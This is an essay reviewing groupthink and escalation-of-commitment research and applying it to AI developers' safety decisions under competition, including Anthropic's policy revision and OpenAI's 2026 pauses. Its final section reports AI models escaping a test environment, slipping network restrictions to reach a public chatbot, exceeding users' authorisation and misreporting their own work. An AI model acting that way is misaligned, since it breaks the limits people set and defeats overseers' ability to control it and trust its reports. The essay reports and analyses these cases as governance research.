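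The successful teams resembled Janis's description of vigilant decision making and the failing teams resembled groupthink, but the fit was far from perfect. Descriptions based on other theories distinguished success from failure better. The successful teams had some features of groupthink, such as risk-taking, cohesion, and strong, opinionated leaders. The failing teams showed some signs of vigilance, including internal debate, which they took to the point of factionalism.

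The successful teams also had strong leaders, so strong leadership can't explain the failures. This is compatible with the laboratory finding that leaders who promote an option early narrow the discussion, because how firm an executive's opinions are doesn't determine whether they welcome objections.

A companion study of nine companies, including Eastman Kodak, also suggests that the leader's personality plays a limited role. Adams (1998) reported in *Teamwork Leads to Business Success* that healthy dynamics in the senior team mattered more to financial success than having a chief executive with strong personality traits. But chief executives usually choose their teams and run their meetings, so some of the effect of good teamwork may be an effect of leadership.

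Both studies relied on historical accounts, so they have the same hindsight problem as the foreign policy studies. Failure may also have caused the quarreling, rather than the reverse, since executives at a failing company have more to quarrel about.

*Top management team behavioral integration, decision quality, and organizational decline* surveyed executives from 116 top management teams. Teams that reported more behavioral integration, which roughly means sharing information and making decisions jointly, made better strategic decisions, and their companies were less prone to decline. Executives may flatter themselves too, but the result is consistent with the Q-sort study's finding that working closely together isn't a danger in itself.

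### Fear narrows attention

Outside pressure might damage a group's decisions even when its members aren't seeking harmony. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that a threat to the vital interests of a person, group or organisation narrows attention, so that less information gets in through fewer channels, and concentrates control in fewer hands, higher up the hierarchy. They argued that both effects make the most familiar response more likely. They based this threat-rigidity theory on a review of earlier research and had no new data.

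A familiar response is often a good one, as when a crew falls back on its fire drill, but it does harm when the threat is new and the old response no longer works. The theory applies even if the members of a group dislike each other, as when a frightened chief executive stops consulting colleagues in a team whose members all detest one another.

Prospect theory, a rival to this theory, holds that people facing a loss take more risks to avoid it. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* separated the aspects of threat that matter to each theory. It found that threats affected companies' actions as earlier research predicted, but opportunities did not.

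Asija and Ringov's *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* provides better evidence of causation. It uses a quasi-natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researchers' control expose some firms to a threat more than others. The threat of losing knowledge made firms' research and development more rigid, though under some conditions firms stayed adaptable.

Rigidity may also affect only part of what a company does. The management scholar Clark Gilbert reported in 2005 that newspapers which saw the internet as a threat spent more on their online editions but clung harder to their old routines.

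Some experiments on individuals suggest that threat does not always make people rigid. In a doctoral thesis, Laycock found that people under threat did worse at a decision task. They responded more to short-term rewards and were less likely to persist with one choice, so rigidity did not explain their worse performance. In a second task they responded more to feedback, though they also relied more on their current beliefs. If executives react the same way, a threatened company may be as likely to chase quick gains as to repeat an old strategy.

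It would be premature to say that threatened companies generally make worse decisions, because reviewers have not settled the question. According to DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) in *Old Habits Die Hard*, the theory that threat produces rigidity is popular, but researchers have often applied it without keeping to its assumptions and have done little to develop it. The review calls for research on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. Findings also often conflict in related research on how companies react when they learn how well they are performing. *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a meta-analysis of 113 studies, set out to reconcile them.

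Nokia is a useful case because the threat came from competitors. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines how the company lost its lead in mobile phones between 2005 and 2010. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pressured middle managers without telling them how serious the threat was. Middle managers feared their superiors and colleagues, and held back bad news. As a result, top managers thought Nokia's technology was better than it was.

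The threat from a rival seems to have worsened this company's judgment, and cohesion seems to have had little to do with it. But the researchers studied only one failure, after the fact, and did not compare it with an equally frightened company that succeeded.

### Too much faith in the group

In a 1998 paper reworking Janis's model, the management scholar Glen Whyte argued that fiascoes come from groups that overestimate their collective efficacy, meaning their ability to do what the situation requires. Such groups are less vigilant and take risks that a more modest group would refuse.

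Past success is an obvious source of such confidence, so if Whyte is right, the leading company may be more likely to misjudge than one that is falling behind. Janis held nearly the opposite view, that recent failure and low self-esteem make groupthink more likely.

In 1997 Whyte and two colleagues tested part of the idea on individuals. They raised some people's confidence in their own ability and found that those people were more willing to keep investing in a failing project. In 2005 Kevin Tasa and Whyte studied groups and found that vigilance rose with collective efficacy (a group's belief in its own ability) up to a point and then fell.

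Choi and Kim suggested that group identity might work similarly, with moderate amounts helping performance and large amounts harming it. That would reconcile their confident teams' good performance with Whyte's view. But almost any result will fit this explanation unless researchers can say in advance how much confidence is too much.

### Denial that spreads

Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013) presents a mathematical model in which people ignore bad news because they enjoy looking forward to a good future, even though they know this may lead them to make mistakes. Whether denial is worth the risk depends partly on what their colleagues do.

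In the model, denial spreads through a team when one member's denial harms the others. If she keeps spending on a hopeless product, for example, she makes the truth worse for her colleagues, which gives them more reason to avoid it. When her denial helps them, perhaps because she works harder than the odds justify, the truth becomes easier to accept and denial limits itself. Nobody in the model learns from anyone else or wants to conform.

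Bénabou's condition for a group that could settle into either realism or denial is

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the probability, before any news arrives, that the project is good. Working on a good project has value θH, and working on a bad one has value θL. A share α of each person's result depends on their own work, and the remaining 1 − α depends on other people's.

The left side of the condition reflects how tempting it would be to believe the project is good even if other people's denial did no extra damage. The right side is the damage their denial does to each person. The condition can hold only if θL is negative, meaning carrying on with a bad project is worse than stopping.

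Imagine two founders, Ana and Ben, who share the results of their work equally, so α is 0.5. Their product has a 90% chance of being good. Each founder's work adds 10 in total if the product is good and destroys 10 if it is bad. The left side of the condition is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the condition holds.

Now both of them receive the same bad news. Each can accept it and stop work, or ignore it and continue. Continuing costs 1 in effort, and ignoring the news costs 0.5 in mental strain. They don't discount the future, and looking forward to a result counts for 0.6 times as much as the result itself. Ana's payoffs are:

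| | Ben accepts the news | Ben ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts the news | 0 | −8 |
| Ana ignores it | −0.5 | −6.7 |

If Ben accepts the news and Ana ignores it, she gains 6 in hope (0.6 × 10) but loses 5 from her own work and 1.5 in effort and strain, so she would do better to accept it too.

If Ben ignores the news and Ana accepts it, she loses 5 from his work and 3 from dreading that loss, for a total of 8. If she ignores it too, she loses 10 from their combined work and 1.5 in effort and strain but gets 4.8 back in hope, for a net loss of 6.7. Ignoring the news is now her better choice. Hope is worth less here because someone who habitually ignores bad news can't fully trust her own optimism. She goes back to the original 90% chance, which makes the expected result 8 rather than 10.

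Ben is in the same position, so each founder does best by copying the other. Each is 6.7 worse off when both are in denial than when both are realistic.

A greater danger can end the denial. Suppose each founder's work on a bad product would destroy 20 instead of 10. If Ben ignored the news, Ana would get −16 by accepting it and −17.3 by ignoring it, so she would accept it and joint denial would no longer be stable. Bénabou shows that worse news can instead push a realistic group into denial if its members are tied together more closely or start out more certain of success.

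There is better evidence that individuals deny bad news than that denial spreads from person to person. Bénabou cited experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs less after bad news about their own intelligence than after good news. He also cited a study of the American housing bubble, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak. The managers seem to have believed in the boom, since they risked their own money on it. But Bénabou acknowledged that no one had yet formally studied this kind of thinking at the level of a firm or market.

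Bénabou's model also predicts that subordinates will copy a leader's denial when the leader's mistakes could cost them their jobs and their own mistakes barely affect the leader. At Nokia, false optimism also spread upwards, because people lower down were afraid to correct it. The model leaves out that kind of fear, since everyone in it sees the same news.

Bénabou's model gives a reason to act in advance. Before any news arrives, Ana and Ben would each gain 1.75 on average from an arrangement that guaranteed realism. Part of the gain comes from being able to trust good news, because they would know they don't ignore bad news. But once bad news arrives, people who care a great deal about hope may all prefer to silence whoever reports it. Bénabou therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers and dissenters beforehand. His argument supports rules that make bad news hard to ignore, but not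 necessarily rules that fix the decision itself.

### Which accounts need cohesion or threat

The accounts disagree about what has to be present before judgment suffers:

| Account | Does it need cohesion? | Does it need external threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Janis's full model (1982) | Yes | Yes |
| Image protection (Turner and colleagues) | Yes, members must identify with the group | Yes, to the group's image |
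| Threat-rigidity | No | Yes |
| Excessive collective efficacy (Whyte) | No | No |
| Spreading denial (Bénabou) | No, but members must share the losses | No, but there must be bad news to deny |

Bénabou uses "cohesiveness" for 1 − α, the degree to which members' fortunes depend on one another. Two founders who dislike each other but own equal shares in the same company are cohesive in his sense.

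These differences affect when a leadership team should write its rules. If threat-rigidity theory is right, the team should write them before a competitor catches up. If Whyte is right, a period of success could be a bad time to write them, because the team may be too confident to make them strict. If Bénabou is right, the team should write them before anyone knows whether the news will be good or bad.

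Records of how executives behaved could help distinguish the accounts. When a competitor pulls ahead, threat-rigidity predicts that the chief executive will consult fewer people and return to a familiar strategy. Whyte's account predicts that teams with a long run of success will take the boldest gambles. If Bénabou is right, denial should be strongest among people who have most of their wealth in the company and cannot easily leave, and colleagues who could sell their shares or find another job should recognize the trouble sooner.

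## Tests of the countermeasures

A remedy for groupthink can work even if Janis was wrong about the causes, so the remedies need separate tests. For example, a leader who speaks last may improve a meeting whether or not cohesion was the problem.

Janis made nine recommendations for preventing groupthink, and regarded them as speculative until researchers had tested them better. In Rose's summary, they are:

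- Every member acts as a critical evaluator, and the leader encourages open criticism.
- Leaders keep their own preferences to themselves at the outset.
- Several groups with different leaders work on the same question in parallel.
- The group splits into subgroups to assess whether a proposal is feasible.
- Members talk the issue over with trusted associates outside the group and report the reactions.
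- Outside experts come in from time to time and challenge the core members.
- At least one member plays devil's advocate at every meeting.
- In a conflict, the group spends extra time interpreting warning signals from rivals and working out what else the rivals might intend.
- The group reconsiders its decision at a second-chance meeting before going public.

All nine countermeasures change how a group deliberates without limiting what it may decide, so a leadership team could follow every one and still release a model it should have held back.

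In 2011, Rose was still calling for more tests of the preventive steps. The advice to leaders has the best support, because the laboratory studies of leadership are consistent with it. The second-chance meeting is more doubtful, since Turner and colleagues warned that a group worried about its image may use it to defend itself.

### Making members answer for the decision

Janis's list of remedies does not include accountability, the expectation that members will have to justify their decision to someone. Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld (1991), in *Managing Group Decision Making Processes*, tested it on 140 social science students from three Dutch universities, who played prison administrators. Some expected to answer for the decision individually, some expected to answer for it as a group, and the rest did not expect to answer for it.

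The researchers designed the task to encourage the defensive kind of groupthink rather than overoptimism. They predicted that individual accountability would work best because members could not use the group to avoid personal responsibility.

The prediction held. Accountable groups found it harder to agree and chose less risky options. Their members tried harder to influence the decision, and influence was more evenly spread among them. Collective accountability had a weaker effect than individual accountability but still produced fewer symptoms of groupthink than no accountability.

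Less risky decisions aren't always better ones, since an administrator who fears blame may turn down a sensible reform. Esser lists better decisions among the results, but Kroon and colleagues mention only less risky ones in their published summary. The direction of the effect probably also depends on who asks for the justification. Executives have a reason to be cautious when they answer to a safety regulator, but may have a reason to hurry when they answer to investors worried about market share.

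A 1992 follow-up with 171 students in 44 groups compared men with women. According to Esser, accountable groups of men shared influence more evenly and kept questioning their procedures and objectives throughout the discussion. Groups of women shared influence most evenly when nobody held them accountable. Rose calls the experiment inconclusive on accountability. With three kinds of accountability and two sexes, each combination had only about seven groups, so the difference between men and women could easily be chance.

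Accountable groups gave lower estimates of their own ability, regardless of sex. This is useful if Whyte is right that groups get into trouble by overrating themselves, but Esser lists no improvement in the quality of the accountable groups' decisions.

A group that is held accountable can still choose anything it is prepared to defend. Accountability requires someone outside the group who can demand an explanation, and leaders have to grant that power before they have something they would rather not explain.

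### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

Charlan Nemeth has compared devil's advocates, whom Janis recommended, with people who really disagree. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a book extract in the magazine Spirituality & Health.

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. The options ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant received from the other three were scripted. In one condition, all three agreed with the participant. In the others, one of the three argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and used identical arguments in both cases.

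Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, whereas those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of their initial position.

In the second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds while an accomplice typed dissenting arguments from a script. The dissent was presented either as sincere or as coming from one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Sincere dissent led people to think of more solutions afterwards, and more creative ones, but none of the devil's advocates had this effect, even the one known to believe the assigned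 position.

That last result is surprising. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

Both experiments measured what individuals thought or wrote after the discussion, so they don't show that a group with a sincere dissenter makes a better decision. The accomplice who dissented followed a script, so couldn't answer objections as a good devil's advocate would, and had no boss in the room. Roger Boisjoly at Morton Thiokol and George Ball in Johnson's administration were sincere, persistent and well informed, but their superiors overruled them.

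Other research is more favourable to devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk, which found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a related method in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, whereas case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad also points out that the experiments left out leadership. This omission is serious because a chief executive who has already announced a preference may respond to an assigned critic quite differently than a group of equals would.

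Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings may be compatible. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth's most striking comparison was with a sincere critic. A devil's advocate may therefore be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

Two studies of three-person groups help to test this, because each varied both real disagreement and the use of a devil's advocate. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. In some groups, everyone favoured the same option, while in others a minority favoured a different one. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. A group that strongly favours an option tends to look for information that supports it, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

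Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study escalation of commitment, the tendency to stay with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps a devil's advocate makes it easier for people who already disagree to say so.

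If sincere disagreement provides most of the benefit, a leader can't create it by assigning someone to disagree. The leader has to choose colleagues who see things differently and keep them. This changes who deliberates but doesn't bind the group, which can still hear the minority out and go ahead anyway.

### A jury with a procedure

The jury that acquitted the car maker John DeLorean in 1984, which Neck and Moorhead studied, is the main case in which researchers credit a methodical procedure with preventing groupthink. But the jury also lacked a leader who pushed for one verdict, so we can't tell from this case whether the procedure or the leadership mattered. Jurors also have less to defend than executives do, because they did not start the project they are judging, will not compete with another jury, and disband when the trial ends.

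A methodical procedure changes how a group deliberates, but a jury is also bound by a rule. The judge tells the jurors what the prosecution has to prove and how certain they must be, and they aren't supposed to lower that standard because they are tired or the public wants a conviction. Before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof shifted to Thiokol's engineers without Robert Lund noticing. A written standard might have made the shift obvious. Neck and Moorhead's case can't show how much the legal standard helped the DeLorean jury, since every criminal jury has one.

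### Unanimity and failing projects

The DeLorean jury also had to reach a unanimous verdict, as American federal law requires in criminal trials. *Psychological Entrapment in Group Decision-Making* (Kameda and Sugimori, 1993) found a drawback to requiring unanimity, which looks like a safeguard because it gives every member a veto.

In two experiments, three-person groups had to make an initial decision either by majority or unanimously. The groups that had to be unanimous became trapped more often in the course they had chosen. The results suggested that this was due to how similar members' opinions were at the start and to a norm of rationalising within the group. This fits Janis's observation that groups stay loyal to policies they have already adopted. A natural interpretation is that a majority vote, unlike a unanimous one, leaves someone who opposed the plan from the start and can say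 so when it goes wrong.

The experiments tested whether groups persist with a decision, not whether groups that must decide unanimously make better initial decisions. If every executive has to approve a release, a single worried executive can stop a bad one. But if they all approve and the release goes badly, they may be slower to withdraw the model. Requiring unanimity to continue would instead let any member end the project, but Kameda and Sugimori varied only the rule for the first decision.

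Later evidence suggests that the effect of a decision rule depends on the situation. In *Decision rules, escalation of commitment and sensitivity to framing in group decision-making*, Curseu, Schruijer and Fodor (2016) tested 233 professionals with project management experience. They compared a collaborative rule, where the group decides together, with a consultative rule, where one person decides after hearing the others. The collaborative rule increased escalation when the group had already spent money and reduced it when the group had already spent time. AI developers spend a great deal of both on a model, so this result gives them little guidance on which rule to use.

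A voting rule does bind a group, but only on how many members must agree. It leaves them free to agree on anything.

### Minimum targets for individuals

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) came closer to testing a precommitment. Simonson and Staw compared several ways of getting people to respond to evidence that an investment was failing. Participants decided individually how much more to invest after bad news about an earlier choice.

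Three methods worked best at reducing people's commitment to a failing investment. One made a bad outcome less threatening to whoever had made the choice. Another had people set minimum targets in advance, on the understanding that missing them would lead to a change of policy. The third evaluated people on how they made the decision rather than on how it turned out. Evaluating them on the outcome made them more committed to the investment. Telling people to be thorough by listing each option's advantages and disadvantages was not among the most effective methods.

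The finding on minimum targets is the most relevant to precommitment, and the targets seem to have worked without enforcement. Simonson and Staw measured how much people went on to invest, so someone whose investment missed its target could presumably have kept spending. The target may have helped just by making it harder to redefine failure afterwards. If so, even a rule that leaders can overturn has some value, but the experiment did not test leaders who badly want to overturn it, such as Lawrence Mulloy, who waived his own launch constraint on the shuttle six times.

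The result for reduced threat agrees with the experiment on groups in which an excuse reversed the damage from threat. This agreement is some reason to trust the result, since the two studies used different tasks and the second used groups. Reducing threat gives people less to defend when they look at the evidence, but it does not bind anyone.

FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the accountability results, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. They first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could. When that did not reproduce the effects, they ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. The atlas lists no attempt to repeat the result on minimum targets, so it is unclear whether that result would replicate.

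### If-then plans for groups

A limited search found no experiment in which groups set a stopping rule before the pressure began and then had to decide whether to follow it, though one may exist.

The nearest substitute is Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer's *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (2015). In their first study, 39 groups of three students each played a city council committee that was building a kindergarten. Each group made three unanimous decisions about how much of the budget to spend on it. The news about the project was all good before the first decision, mixed before the second, and mostly bad before the third, when it included oil contamination in the sandbox.

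All the groups first adopted the goal of making the best possible investment decisions. About half also resolved to judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. The others made the same resolution as an if-then plan: if they were about to make an investment decision, they would judge the project in that way. Members learned their resolution by repeating it silently, imagining carrying it out and writing it down twice.

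The two sets of groups invested similar shares of the budget at first. After the news got worse, the groups with the if-then plan cut their investment and the others did not. The published statistics imply a difference of at least 0.7 standard deviations in both later rounds. That is large, but with 39 groups only differences above about 0.65 would have been statistically significant, so the true effect may be smaller.

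A second study, with 46 groups, added a control condition with no stated goal. The groups also learned that spending less would only slow the project down, which made moderate spending more clearly the right choice. Groups with the if-then plan kept their spending moderate, while groups that had only resolved to make the best decision escalated as much as the controls.

So groups can decide something in advance that changes how they react to bad news, and the form of the resolution matters. The plan specified how they should look at the project, which changed their deliberation, but it left every investment decision open, including when to stop. The if-then commitments that AI developers publish are different, despite the name, because they specify what must happen to the model.

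An if-then plan can also make a group more stubborn. In *Planning and Performance in Small Groups*, groups had to hold up a ball for as long as they could. Those that had planned to ignore their muscle pain and tell themselves they could do well lasted longer than those with a control plan. Persisting was right in an endurance test, but in a failing project, a plan to ignore discouragement would presumably make things worse.

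Wieber and colleagues also mention Staw's more drastic 1981 proposal to take later decisions away from the people who made the first one. This does bind the original group, because it can no longer decide to continue. It also removes the group's need to justify itself, but the new decision makers may face the same rival and investors.

A proper test of precommitment would have some groups write a stopping rule before they knew they had a rival, some write one after the rival had nearly caught up, and some write none. A fourth set would write their rule early but need an outsider's consent to set it aside. The condition for stopping would then be met in every group. Comparing the fourth set with the first would show whether a binding rule has any effect beyond that of a reminder. Some of the projects would have to be worth continuing even after the condition was met, because otherwise the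 most rigid rule would always look best.

Sixty-four groups in each condition would give such an experiment a good chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. That is 256 groups in total, or 768 people in groups of three, and more than twice as many groups as in the largest groupthink experiment on Rose's list.

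## Decisions at AI developers under competitive pressure

Experiments don't yet show whether leaders keep their own rules when a rival is gaining on them, so the best evidence is what AI developers have done. Three episodes are fairly well documented: OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in spring 2024, Anthropic's rewriting of its safety policy in February 2026, and OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 to pause training and hold back a new model. We can use Janis's model to ask the same questions about each. Was the group insulated, did a leader promote one option, and did the group follow a methodical procedure? Was it under outside threat? Did anyone voice dissent or suppress it, and did the group consider alternatives?

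### OpenAI launches GPT-4o

OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July the Washington Post reported, citing three unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that safety testers felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. A member of the testing team said that one week had been enough to finish the tests, but called the timing "squeezed". OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

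The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI executives had wanted to get ahead of Google, and that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the model a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the three other categories it tracked, and its rules allowed it to release medium-risk models. So the rush clearly affected the testing, but it may not have changed the decision to release the model.

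Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, resigned within two days of the launch. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had evidently argued his case inside the company and lost, as George Ball did over Vietnam.

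The same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, said that refusing to sign had put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company released most former employees from the promise.

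These agreements applied to departing employees, so they don't explain why anyone would have kept quiet before the launch. They mainly limited what the public could learn afterwards, although an employee who expects to leave one day may also become more careful.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter on a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence concerns about risk, to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who go public when other channels have failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

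OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. In September 2024 Altman left that committee, which became an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. But in April 2025 OpenAI gave itself more room to relax its requirements, revising its safety framework to say that it might adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

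### Anthropic keeps a commitment, then drops one

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments in which the company pledged to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

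Anthropic acted on the policy in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. It activated safeguards known as ASL-3, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026), which announced the new policy, described these safeguards as feasible at a reasonable cost to the company. But eight days before activating them, Anthropic had amended the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as technical employees who might try to steal a model. The company may have been correcting an unrealistic requirement or weakening one it was about to have to meet, and the timing is consistent with both.

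Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to maintain its existing safeguards, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals. Stronger protections for more dangerous models, such as security that could stop most state-backed thieves, are now only recommendations for the industry.

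Anthropic gave several reasons. A company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research, while the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge but longer studies remained inconclusive. The American government had shown little interest in safety rules. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the protections the old policy implied, since a RAND report described the highest level of security as not currently possible.

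Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had helped design such policies in 2023 and had written the Carnegie report on if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2026) argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old rule was distorting Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause. So he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wished the pressure weren't there.

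A serious difficulty for precommitment is that a rule to stop if the model is dangerous still leaves the company's leaders to decide whether it is dangerous, and gives them a strong reason to decide that it isn't. The obvious remedy is to have someone else make that decision. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has withheld important information from the public version. Karnofsky defends setting the threshold this late, arguing that outside review is experimental and suitable reviewers are hard to find.

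He also believes Anthropic's models would be easier to misuse if the old policy had never existed, because blocking dangerous requests took work from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal settled whether they would do it. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. The policy seems to have worked partly as a reminder that was awkward to ignore, like the minimum targets that made people less committed to failing investments.

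### When a rival is close

Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay, both for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument but it cannot yet.

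The delay for a leader lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it lapses when a rival closes in. According to the groupthink argument, that is when leaders most need a rule. Anthropic would answer that the lapse is deliberate. In its view, pausing alone with a less careful rival close behind would make the world more dangerous, so a rule shouldn't require it. The two sides disagree about whether a pause would do any good, and studies of group psychology can't settle that.

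The old policy also had exceptions. Its first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle. The new policy changes Anthropic's default promise from strong safeguards that it might lower to weaker ones that it might raise.

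Many people had understood the promise as firmer than that. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another said that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that such claims were probably partly true, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what.

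Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that admitting the change early was better than silently breaking the commitment later. He still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made future agreements between companies and governments harder. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticizes the company for replacing the one line that could have prevented a release with one that documents it.

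Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that Anthropic had dropped the pledge, but they came around to the new policy. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and preferred that the company say so rather than maintain a commitment it would not follow. But they argue that if competition is the underlying problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for regulation.

The dispute about revising the policy began before version 3.0. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article about earlier changes, asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's board must approve any change after consulting an outside trust. Karnofsky says getting the policy changed took him about a year. This process probably rules out a panicky change just before a release, but it can't protect a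 rule from leaders who have gradually come to think it mistaken.

### Reasons or rationalisations?

Anthropic was under pressure when it published version 3.0. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes him and adds that Trump administration officials were reportedly threatening to end a $200 million Pentagon contract because Anthropic didn't want its technology used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

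The Pentagon dispute is a poor explanation for the change, because Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, before Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract. Anthropic was also still insisting on its limits on military use, so the threat hadn't made it concede everything. Competition is a better explanation, and one Anthropic itself gives. But responding to competition doesn't necessarily mean that the leadership was deluded by it. If pausing alone really would hand the lead to a more reckless company, a calm and well-run group would notice that too.

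Knowing what would have led the same people to the opposite conclusion would help distinguish a considered judgment from a rationalisation. Karnofsky says he has a private document about when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, and that he may adapt it for publication. A published version that named those circumstances in advance would be good evidence that the reasoning could have gone the other way. He declines to turn the document into a commitment because he doubts that anyone can specify the conditions well enough.

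### OpenAI stops, and starts again

Competition does not always prevent caution, since OpenAI paused training twice and withheld a model within two months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, reported that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment where it was being tested.

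On 20 September a different model, which was supposed to be offline during training, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models.

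Eight days later it emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said that the persistence that made the model better at finishing difficult tasks could lead it to exceed its limits.

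These decisions are evidence against a crude version of the groupthink argument, but weaker evidence than they first appear. The pauses followed security failures that were already damaging the company, so both pausing and continuing would hurt it. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so a company might hold it back for commercial reasons alone. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a new model to sell.

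It's also unclear whether any rule written in advance required OpenAI to stop. Jain's "bar" could be a written standard or a judgment that senior staff made at the time. If it was a judgment, the episode shows senior staff using their discretion well, which weakens the case for binding them with advance commitments.

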